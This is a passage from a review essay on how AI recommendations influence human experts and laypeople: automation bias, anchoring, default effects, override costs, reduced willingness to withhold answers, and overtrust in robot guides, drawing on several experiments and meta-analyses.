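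The researchers first measured automation bias by counting cases in which an expert had been right without the AI and then accepted its wrong answer. This happened about 7% of the time, within the 6% to 11% range found by earlier studies in other medical fields. This measure is stricter than the one in the mammography experiment because it excludes experts who would have been wrong anyway. Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate.

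To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a statistical model that treated each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The two had nearly equal weight. Equal weights are ideal when two sources are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, so this pull isn't necessarily excessive. The model may also overstate the AI's influence. The first estimate was made two weeks earlier, so it is an imperfect record of what the expert would have said on the day. Even if the experts had ignored the AI, their second estimates would have resembled the AI's to some extent, because both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image.

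Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct answers more often, but when they did, they ended up further from the truth. They also relied more on the AI overall. This was partly sensible, because time pressure made unaided estimates worse and the AI reduced that damage. Earlier experiments on time pressure had conflicting results. Rice and colleagues found in 2008 that people relied more on automation when short of time, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that they relied on it less.

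The pathologists who were confident when working alone relied less on the AI, but those who were confident while using it relied on it more. If a supervisor asks experts whether they are sure after the AI has answered, the most confident may therefore be those who are following it.

### A harsh mark from a machine

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether the same advice has less effect when it comes from a colleague rather than an algorithm. Each of 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Half of them read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an algorithm had. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five parts of the answer were correct. The suggested mark was too harsh in one version, where four parts were correct and the student deserved 8, and too lenient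 in the other, where one part was correct and the student deserved 2.

The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far each was from the fair mark. In the harsh version, the average distance was about 1.39 points when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labelled as the algorithm's. Goulas and colleagues emphasise a regression estimate of the difference, 0.30 points or 22%, which is larger than the 0.20-point gap between the averages. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

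The label's effect was small compared with how far marks were from the fair mark under either label. A teacher who left the mark at the suggested 5 would have been 3 points below the fair mark of 8, and even when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, teachers were off by almost half that much on average. Any teacher could have worked out the fair mark by counting four parts at two points each. But some may have disagreed that every part was worth two points, and nobody graded the exercise without seeing a suggested mark, so it isn't clear how much of the distance the suggestion caused. The teachers also had little at stake, since the student's mark was hypothetical and the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity.

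Goulas and colleagues explain the result for harsh marks by the ability and responsibility that teachers attributed to the algorithm, which they calculate account for more than half of the effect. But teachers in both versions rated the algorithm far less favourably than the colleague, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. A teacher who thinks an algorithm is competent may well leave its mark alone, but that cannot easily explain why teachers in general left its harsh marks alone more than those of a colleague they rated higher. People may also expect machines to be strict and so find a low mark from one less surprising, though the experiment didn't test that.

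### Doctors who refused unsafe doses

In the most realistic of these experiments, doctors rejected most of the bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. The patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each of six patients, the doctors prescribed doses of fluids and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw the AI's recommended doses and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's recommended doses.

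Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The researchers wrote all six, but the physicians believed they came from a real system that had performed well on past data and had not yet been trialled on new patients. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations in the paper's abstract is 92% because it also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague would probably have stopped the dose, but the experiment did not test this.

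Physicians were more likely to hold off and ask for a second opinion after bad advice: they wanted one in 40% of cases before they saw a recommendation and in 57% after they saw an unsafe one. Juniors asked far more often than seniors (70% of the time against 28%), which may be why they let no more unsafe doses through than seniors did. Juniors rejected or asked for help with 94% of the unsafe recommendations they saw, and seniors with 91%.

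Physicians could be influenced by a recommendation even when they refused it. They changed their own prescriptions in 46% of cases after seeing the AI's. The weight of advice, which is the share of the distance they moved towards the AI's recommendation, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. The physicians who moved most towards unsafe doses tended to be those who asked for help. They seem to have doubted both the advice and their own answer, so asking for help was sensible.

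Half of the physicians wore eye-tracking glasses that worked properly. They looked at the AI's screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't look longer at its explanations or go back to the patient's chart. They apparently recognised a strange dose from the dose itself. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then followed a script and tried three times to change the physician's mind. Only two physicians, both junior, agreed to let an unsafe dose run.

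These results are more encouraging for oversight than those of the mammography experiment, but the advice was unusually easy to reject. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could exaggerate how often physicians would stop unsafe advice. The physicians were also under no time pressure and had committed to a dose of their own before seeing the AI's.

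Physicians in the simulation also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 recommendations are unsafe. At the simulation's rates, physicians would stop about 42 of those and 276 of the 950 safe ones, so roughly seven in eight of the recommendations they stopped would be safe. Stopping a safe recommendation does little harm if the physician's own dose is just as good, and sepsis has no single correct dose. But if the AI were better than its users, stopping so many safe recommendations would waste much of its benefit.

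Other doctors have also failed to use good advice. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues with an AI that outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Access to its predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, partly because they often overrode its confident predictions. Sánchez cites a randomised trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. Some of those doctors may have rejected good answers, and others may not have asked the questions that would have produced them.

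### What expertise can catch

How strongly advice influences experts therefore depends heavily on whether their expertise can reveal a problem with it. An intensive-care physician knows the normal dose of noradrenaline and can recognize an abnormal one. A radiologist who sees "probably benign" beside an ambiguous shadow has less to go on. The analysts' statistical skill could not reveal a problem with using yield per hectare, because it was not the wrong measure.

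This may be why the analysts' skills protected them so little. IT之家 reports that the agent's influence did not vary reliably with research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI. But fifty people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and these were experts in statistics, not farming. An agronomist might have had firm views about which measure of productivity matters to a cooperative.

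*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) describes a similar task in which answers could be wrong. Twenty professionals with different levels of data science skill used the same AI agent on a hiring test from a large American company, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they finished less of the test. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the pattern fits the mammography results, where experience helped against wrong answers.

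Being able to check a recommendation doesn't help people who don't check it. The Greek teachers had the easiest task of all, with every part of the answer already marked right or wrong, and many still stayed too close to the suggested 5. Younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred to the algorithm most. Familiarity with AI seems to protect people less than skill at the task does. Sánchez also cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians despite their training in AI literacy.

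Highly skilled people can even have more to lose from automated advice. In another experiment that The Transmitter describes, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. Six readers is a very small sample, but the result is plausible because a reader who can find cancers that the software misses gains little from its marks and may be misled when it leaves a cancer unmarked.

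## When does a recommendation become the default?

An expert who could spot a bad recommendation may still let it stand because it has become the default. Most research on defaults concerns forms with a pre-selected answer. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate their organs when donating was the default, compared with 42% when not donating was the default. It also describes a study in which 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when joining was the default, compared with 50% when it was not.

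In the organ-donation experiment, 79% of people agreed to donate when they had to choose without a default. Agreement was only 3 points higher when donation was the default, but 37 points lower when refusal was. This is partly because a default can only change the choices of people who would otherwise have chosen differently, and only 21% would have refused. The default of refusing also changed a larger share of the choices it could change. It led nearly half of those who would have donated to refuse, while the default of donating led about one in seven of those who would have refused to donate. An AI system that usually suggests what its users would have done anyway can therefore seem to have little influence, even if suggesting the opposite would change many of their decisions.

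### Three reasons why defaults stick

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses a framework that attributes the effect of defaults to ease, endorsement and endowment.

Ease means that keeping the default takes less effort than changing it, though the difference can be tiny or considerable. People in Chile could once opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later they needed a notarised statement. An AI recommendation saves a person the work of finding an answer, and software that also enters the answer in a form saves them typing it. Disagreeing can also create extra work. The German radiologists had to bring a suspicious scan to a consensus conference if they rejected the "normal" tag.

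Endorsement means that people take the default as a hint about what the form's designer thinks they should do. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted the designer. An AI recommendation is an open endorsement, and an employer who installs the system may seem to endorse its recommendations too. A loan officer could reasonably conclude that the bank wants them to follow its software's suggestions. But reasons for distrust do not always weaken the effect. Investors in Greubel's study followed the chatbot just as readily when they knew it belonged to a bank with a stake in their choice.

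Endowment means people treat the default as something they already have, so giving it up feels like a loss, and losses tend to weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. In one experiment that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite, merely labelling a policy "the status quo" made it more attractive. Suppose an AI recommends a fast-acting drug over a slower one with fewer side effects. A doctor who starts from the recommended drug may see the slower action of the alternative as a loss, while a doctor who starts from the alternative may see the recommended drug's additional side effects as a loss. This can happen even if the software has not pre-selected anything, as long as the doctor compares the alternatives with the recommended drug.

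### How strong are defaults?

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. They compared how often people chose an option when it was the default with how often they chose it when they had to opt in. This is the same comparison as the flip rate, with a default in place of a recommendation. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a choice between two options, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by an average of about 27 percentage points.

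The flip rates for AI advice in the previous sections were higher, at 72 points for the analysts' technical decisions and 53 for the chatbot that promoted a fund. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the agent and the chatbot both had a large effect without a pre-selected answer.

Of the 58 datasets, 46 showed a significant default effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Two trained coders rated how strongly each design was likely to involve ease, endorsement and endowment. Each additional point for endorsement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with an effect 0.32 standard deviations larger. Designs that involved endowment had effects 0.31 standard deviations larger than designs that did not, though this result weakened in a further check (*p* = 0.08). Ease made no detectable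 difference to the size of the effect.

Effort can still matter. Jachimowicz and colleagues point out that their studies lacked differences in effort as large as the one between Chile's tick box and its notarised statement. Another review, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, compares six types of intervention that make a behaviour easier or harder. Those that changed the effort required had the largest average effect, at 0.52 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 overall.

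A dispute about publication bias has since cast doubt on much of this literature. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects of nudges and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Such averages are too high if researchers and journals tend to publish successes and leave failures unpublished. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this and put the average at 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08.

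Neither reanalysis settles the question for defaults. Maier's estimate for "structure" nudges, the group that includes defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but the plausible range ran from 0 to 0.43 and the researchers called the evidence undecided. Szaszi and colleagues exempted defaults from their scepticism, citing the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, so the exemption depends on that analysis's checks for publication bias. One check, trim and fill, uses lopsidedness in the published results to estimate what the missing studies would have found. It raised the average for defaults from 0.68 to 0.80, but it cut the average for nudges in general to 0.08. That contrast is encouraging, but Jachimowicz and colleagues urge caution because their results varied so much.

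Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects to the focus on averages. Both reanalysed models imply that some nudges have substantial effects, even though the average is close to zero. The models produce that average by assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around it. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, this assumption implies that many negative results went unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones, so the data alone cannot show which account is correct.

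More recent evidence is also inconclusive. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which structure nudges had an average effect of 0.40 and information nudges 0.23, but the difference was not statistically reliable. It also reports that trials by two government nudge units had about a sixth of the effect found in academic journals, but that comparison left out changes to defaults. *Framing the Default* tested decisions about changing jobs and taking medication, and found a weak default effect or none.

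Defaults can have large effects, but the average of 27 points is a poor guide to the effect of any particular AI system. How the system presents its recommendation probably matters more.

### Shown, pre-filled or automatic

A bank could give a loan officer the same AI verdict in three ways.

| How the officer receives the verdict | If the officer does nothing | To override |
|---|---|---|
| Shown beside an empty form | The application stays undecided | Enter the other verdict, which takes no more typing than following |
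| Already entered in the form | The application stays undecided until the officer confirms | Replace the entry |
| Takes effect at five o'clock | The AI's verdict applies | Object before five |

A verdict that is only shown can still influence an officer through endorsement, and through endowment if the officer starts to treat it as the normal outcome. Accepting it unchecked also saves the officer thought. Pre-filling the verdict makes agreeing physically easier than disagreeing, because the officer can confirm it with one click but has to type a correction. If the verdict takes effect automatically, an officer who is ill or has a full inbox follows the AI without ever seeing its recommendation.

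People can resist even an automatic recommendation. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, intensive-care physicians said they would stop a machine that was about to give an unsafe dose. But the researchers asked them directly, for every patient, whether they would step in. On a real ward, a physician would first have to notice that the machine was about to act, and the simulation could not measure how often physicians would miss this.

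### When correcting the AI takes extra work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how the effort of correcting an AI affects the people who check it. The researchers recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. For each of ten tables, the workers judged whether a suggested figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures but presented them as an AI's. Half of the workers could reject a figure with a click, while the others also had to type the correct one. The analysis covered the last seven tables, for which four of the suggested figures were wrong.

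Workers who had to type a replacement rejected fewer figures, so they missed more of the AI's errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% for the other group (*p* = 0.028). Over seven tables, that is roughly one more correct judgement for every seven workers. The difference disappeared in a regression that adjusted for the workers' characteristics and the time they took.

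Beck and colleagues think the workers were avoiding effort, which would explain the missed errors. Typing a replacement may also have served as a check. A worker who suspects an error and looks for the right figure may discover that the AI's figure was correct, and so not reject it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and both may be true.

Whether the extra work is harmful depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much damage each kind of mistake does. If the AI had been right for most of the tables, workers would have had fewer errors to miss and more correct figures to reject by mistake, so the same reluctance to reject would have helped accuracy more. That reluctance could still be harmful if one missed error did more damage than several needless corrections.

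Trust in AI seems to have mattered too. Among workers who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those with more favourable views of it missed more errors. It made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that workers' trust was formed before the task and barely changed during it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no effect either.

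The workers also needed to know what counted as an error. They caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of figures that broke the rules about which emissions to count. Beck and colleagues did not include a group that worked without AI suggestions, so the experiment does not show how many of these errors people would have made on their own.

Typing a number takes little effort. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would also reject fewer recommendations if they had to document and justify each rejection, as rules on written reasons require. They would have to consider both the effort of overriding a recommendation and the consequences of being wrong.

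### When a mistake costs more because it went against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) built a mathematical model of those consequences in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a recommendation provides evidence about the risk and also makes some mistakes worse for the person deciding. A doctor who misses an illness after the AI recommended a test suffers more than one who misses the same illness without any recommendation, although the patient is equally ill in both cases.

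Suppose a doctor must decide whether to act, for example by ordering a test. Acting needlessly does 1 unit of harm, missing a case does 4, and correct decisions do none. If the risk that the patient is ill is *p*, the expected harm is 4*p* from not acting and 1 − *p* from acting. These are equal when *p* is 20%, so the doctor should act when the risk is higher than that.

Now suppose that any mistake made by going against the recommendation adds 4 to the doctor's loss. If the AI recommended acting, the loss from a missed case is 8, and the doctor acts when 8*p* is greater than 1 − *p*. If the AI recommended not acting, the loss from a needless action is 5, and the doctor acts when 4*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*).

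| AI's recommendation | Cost of a missed case | Cost of a needless action | Doctor acts above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Act | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| Do not act | 4 | 5 | 56% |

If a needless action causes a loss of *n* and a missed case causes a loss of *m*, the probability threshold for acting without a recommendation is *n*/(*n* + *m*). If either mistake causes an additional loss of *e* when it goes against the AI's recommendation, the threshold falls to *n*/(*n* + *m* + *e*) when the AI recommends acting and rises to (*n* + *e*)/(*n* + *m* + *e*) when it recommends not acting.

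The doctor follows the AI's recommendation whenever they estimate the patient's risk at between 11% and 56%. This estimate already takes the recommendation into account as evidence, so the doctor isn't misjudging the risk. Suppose 100 patients each have a 50% risk and the AI recommends not acting. The doctor does nothing and misses about 50 cases, for a loss of 200. Acting on all 100 would have led to about 50 needless actions, for a loss of only 50. But the doctor's own expected loss would then have been 250, because a needless action counts more heavily against the doctor when it goes against the advice.

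McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why such an extra cost might exist. One is institutional, since a bad outcome after an override may lead to an audit, a lawsuit or a public outcry. The other is loss aversion, if people judge outcomes relative to the recommended action. If losses count twice as much as gains, going against advice doubles the cost of a mistake. A missed case then costs 8 and a needless action costs 2, which gives thresholds of 11% and 33%. The 56% threshold requires a much heavier penalty for needless action than this degree of loss aversion would produce.

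Institutions may barely penalise needless action. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to be sued, and that nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. If only missed cases carry the extra penalty, a recommendation to act still lowers the threshold to 11%, while a recommendation not to act leaves it at 20%, so any pressure is towards acting, the cautious choice.

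The model can also include a fixed penalty for any override, mistaken or not, to represent, for example, the time needed to type a correction. If the penalty is 0.5, the threshold is 10% after a recommendation to act and 30% after a recommendation not to. If it is more than 1, the doctor will act on every recommendation to act, even when certain that the patient is healthy, because the penalty for overriding is larger than the penalty for acting needlessly.

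In the model, a recommendation can be worse than none when the penalty for overriding it is very high and the doctor knows much more than the AI, because the doctor then ignores good information to avoid the penalty. Also in the model, an AI designed to advise should sometimes recommend something different from what it would do if it decided alone. For example, if doctors follow "act" too readily, the AI should recommend it less often.

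McLaughlin and Spiess assume an extra penalty for overriding a recommendation but do not measure it, so their model's relevance depends partly on whether people blame those who override. They cite Albright's study of bail decisions, which found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks, the kind of effect the model predicts. Showing only that people follow recommendations would be weaker evidence, because they might do so just because the recommendation changed their estimate of the risk. A better test would compare people who give the same estimate of the risk after receiving opposite recommendations. If their decisions still differ with the recommendation, it has changed more than their beliefs.

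### Why doctors dismiss drug alerts

Prescribing software often warns doctors about possible drug interactions or dosing problems, and doctors dismiss most of the routine warnings. This seems hard to reconcile with the idea that people stick to a machine's recommendation, especially when they could be blamed for ignoring a safety warning.

When a prescribing alert appears, the default is the doctor's own prescription. The doctor has already chosen a drug and can usually proceed with a click, whereas following the alert means finding another drug or dose and entering a new order. Dismissing the alert is therefore easier, and endowment also favours it because the doctor would otherwise have to give up a choice already made. The alert's endorsement of a change is also weak if earlier alerts mostly concerned risks that the doctor knew about or considered trivial.

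Dismissing an alert can also be the right decision. Suppose one alert in 20 points to a real danger, and the consequences are the same as in the example above. The risk is 5%, which is below even the 11% threshold of a doctor who fears being blamed for ignoring advice. The effort of changing the order raises the threshold further. But a doctor who has dismissed many irrelevant alerts may stop reading them and miss the one that matters.

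An interruption can still change decisions when stronger evidence supports it. Radiologists accepted nearly half of the German screening software's alerts, although these too appeared after they had made a decision. The software showed alerts only for highly suspicious scans, so radiologists had better reason to expect an alert to be right.

A hospital could turn a drug warning into a default by having its software switch the prescription to a safer one and letting the doctor switch it back. A doctor who clicked "confirm" without reading would then follow the recommendation, whereas the same click on an ordinary alert overrides the warning.

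## Does a recommendation make people less willing to hold off?

A doctor who doubts an AI's recommendation can hold off instead of following or overriding it. But the recommendation may make holding off less likely, because it gives the doctor an answer when they would otherwise have none.

### Why people postpone choices

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, reported several studies in which a longer or better list of options made people less likely to choose. This contradicts the classical theory of choice, in which a person gives every option a value and picks the highest. People postponed more when each of two options had an advantage over the other than when one was clearly better. Tversky and Shafir attributed this to conflict, saying that people with good reasons on both sides look for a way to avoid choosing.

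Some of the conflict comes from people not knowing what they want. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No Choice Option*, found that how close the options were mattered less after people had practised weighing the options' features against money. People may also hold off because they want more information, or because they expect to regret a wrong choice more than a late one.

Even a weak reason to prefer one option can end the conflict. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed that people look for reasons that settle the conflict and justify the choice to themselves and others. Medical Xpress (2016) gives an example from the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia. Someone may be torn between a seven-day cruise to Alaska and a seven-day Caribbean cruise at the same price. If the company adds a six-day Caribbean cruise, also at that price, most people pick the seven-day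 Caribbean one. The extra option gives them no information about which destination they would enjoy more, but it makes the seven-day Caribbean cruise look like a bargain.

In Bhatia's model, people postpone a choice if they have not settled on an option by a certain time. Anything that leads them to settle sooner should therefore reduce postponement, whether or not it is informative. A confident AI recommendation could do this by naming one option and giving the person a reason to choose it, though the facts of the case may be as uncertain as before.

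Extending the example of the doctor's test shows when this does harm. Acting needlessly does 1 unit of harm and missing a case does 4. The doctor can also wait for a result that will settle the question, but the delay does 0.4 units of harm. If the risk that the patient is ill is 40%, acting now does 0.6 units of harm on average and not acting does 1.6. Both are worse than waiting, so the doctor should wait. The AI then recommends acting, and the doctor's estimate of the risk rises to 70%. Acting now seems to do only 0.3 units of harm on average, less than waiting, so the doctor acts. That is the right decision if the recommendation was good enough evidence to justify 70%. If it carried no information, the risk is still 40%, and the doctor has accepted an expected harm of 0.6 instead of 0.4.

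### Film questions and a wrong AI

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, directly tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to withhold an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants typed their answers and were free not to answer. Some had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

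In the first experiment, people could query the model live, but about 10% of requests failed. In the other experiments, they saw answers stored from the first. In the last three experiments, half of the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Withholding an answer didn't change their pay.

| Experiment | AI's answer | Paid for accuracy | Withheld without AI | Withheld with AI |
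|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (314 people) | On request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 2 (310) | On request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 3 (812) | On request | No | 17% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 4 (843) | On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 5 (853) | Shown unasked | No | 35% | 1% |
| | | Yes | 39% | 7% |

With the AI available, people almost stopped withholding answers. Showing the advice unasked had about the same effect as letting people request it, which is unsurprising, since unpaid participants in the third experiment requested it for an average of 5.4 of the six questions. That experiment also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Asking about confidence may have encouraged guessing, which would explain why even people without the AI withheld so few answers in that experiment.

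With the AI, wrong answers replaced correct ones as well as "I don't know". In the fourth experiment, unpaid participants without the AI withheld 32% of answers, got 28% right and got 41% wrong. With it, they withheld 2%, got 11% right and got 88% wrong. Of the 47-percentage-point rise in wrong answers, about 30 points replaced withheld answers and 17 replaced correct ones, so some people must have given up an answer they knew or could have guessed.

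Many participants probably copied the AI. One of its 18 stored answers, that the turtle in the film *Momo* is green, was acceptable under the researchers' marking rules. Another described a white uniform with dark blue trim, which would have passed if a participant had typed only "white". Someone who copied every answer would therefore have scored between about 6% and 11%. Unpaid participants in the fifth experiment, who saw an AI answer to every question, scored 7%.

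Payment made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice less often and got more answers right when the AI was available. Withholding rose clearly in the fourth experiment, by 9 points without the AI and 6 with it, but hardly changed in the third. None of the three experiments supported Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that payment would raise withholding less when people had the AI (*p* = 0.312, 0.506 and 0.784).

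The researchers conclude that payment and the AI had largely independent effects, but that depends on how the change is measured. In proportional terms, payment in the fourth experiment more than quadrupled how often people with the AI withheld answers, and raised it by less than a third among those without. Their prediction fails on either measure. People with the AI did respond to the cost of a mistake, but they withheld answers so rarely without payment that even with it they answered nearly everything.

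### Lower standards or misplaced confidence?

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for responding, so that they answer with less knowledge than they would otherwise require. But the threshold may have stayed the same while people's confidence rose above it. The payment rule makes answering worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more likely to be right than wrong, so a person whose confidence rises from 30% to 76% should switch from withholding the answer to giving it. If participants believed the AI, it made sense for them to answer, even though their belief was mistaken.

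Comparing people who had the AI with equally confident people who didn't would help distinguish these explanations. If those with the AI still withheld less, their threshold must have moved. The third experiment collected confidence ratings, but the paper reports only their averages.

The difference affects what might help. If people are overconfident in the AI, warning them that it often gets film details wrong could lead them to say "I don't know" again. If a ready answer makes people less demanding, they might keep answering even if they believed the warning.

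Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in withholding cannot be sensible reliance on a good tool. Collins's objection to the anchoring experiments applies here too, because participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. They could only go by their experience of AI, which would have been a fair guide for many film questions. When the researchers put the same six questions to leading models in July 2026, every model got the hardest one wrong, but the models were often right on the others. With one of those models, less withholding would have meant more correct answers.

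Trusting the wrong model was still costly. In the fourth experiment, the payment rule implies an average loss over six questions of about 3 cents for people without the AI and 36 cents for people with it. The small loss without the AI shows that unaided people guessed slightly too often, so their rate of withholding isn't ideal either.

Film trivia is a narrow basis for conclusions about hospitals or courts. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the effect wherever an AI readily gives a confident answer, because they think it depends on fluency and not on the subject. That is plausible for questions people look up out of curiosity. But most participants had at most a vague memory of the film, while a radiologist can often see something in the scan that conflicts with the AI's answer, and has professional reasons to admit doubt.

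The measure of withholding was also crude because it included blank responses and random typing. Some of these may have come from boredom, and bored participants who saw an AI's answer could easily copy it instead of leaving the box empty. A hesitant "green?" counted as an answer, although a colleague who heard it would know to check. People with the AI may have expressed some doubt in this way. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test an AI that is usually right or decisions with larger stakes, including stakes for a person's reputation.

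### Puzzles that people could check

People also follow wrong answers that they could check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes some thought. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting one to each puzzle, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

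In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could use it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, but when they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, and those who had encountered more of its wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

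Shaw and Nave measured people's accuracy, their confidence and how often they followed the chatbot, but not whether they declined to answer. Their experiments therefore cannot confirm that people hold off less often when given a recommendation, though they support one explanation for it. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. People who hold off only when in doubt would therefore have had little more reason to do so when the chatbot was wrong.

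That experiment also tested payment combined with immediate feedback. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned right away whether they had been correct. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave when they consulted it, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't simply become more suspicious of the chatbot. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the money. Feedback probably helped by exposing the chatbot's mistakes, since people could then work through the next puzzle themselves. Trivia participants who grew suspicious were less able to work out the answer, and "I don't know" was often their best response.

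### Following a robot into danger

People have less opportunity to hold off in an emergency. The Korean news report *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of California, Merced. They put about 300 students in a virtual copy of a real laboratory, where a robot guide took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. Then a fire or a shooting began. The robot announced an emergency and told the students to follow it, and 59% of them walked past safe exits or hiding places towards the flames or gunfire.

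The researchers worked to make the danger feel real. Students in the fire scenario smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt the warmth of a heater, and those in the shooting scenario heard recorded screams and breaking glass. When the robot shut down, every student fled or hid at once. They evidently understood the danger and could find somewhere safer to go.

But students might also have followed the robot because they thought the experiment required it. The shutdown result doesn't rule this out, because those students would have had no robot to follow after it shut down. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the same explanation for an earlier experiment at Georgia Tech, along with politeness and a belief that there was no real danger.

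In that experiment, people faced a mock fire in a real building. R&D World (2016) reports that 37 of the 42 participants followed the robot, three left through the marked emergency exit and two stayed with the robot to wait for further instructions. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), people followed the robot even after it had proved unreliable, and some did so after the researchers told them it had broken down. The researchers found only one thing that put people off, which was a mistake by the robot during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

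Only two of those 42 people held off, and standing beside a robot in a burning building is not the cautious choice. These experiments mainly show that people fail to override a guide. The guide's advice can also be to wait. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a similar shooting scenario in which the robot led the person to a room to hide and, after a minute, asked them to look out of the door. Following the robot meant first holding off, then giving up a hiding place while the shooting continued.

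### Simulated decisions to kill

Researchers at the same university also studied decisions in which waiting could save a life. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and Clingo, 2024) describes two experiments, which had 135 and 423 participants according to the Houston Herald. Participants judged whether figures in a simulated drone operation were enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion and then made a final choice. The robot's advice was random.

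About two-thirds of people changed their minds when the robot disagreed with them, according to UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*. First choices were right about 70% of the time and final choices about 50%. These figures must be rough, because if the robot disagreed half the time and people switched two-thirds of those times, accuracy should have fallen only to about 57%. Always following random advice would have lowered it to 50%.

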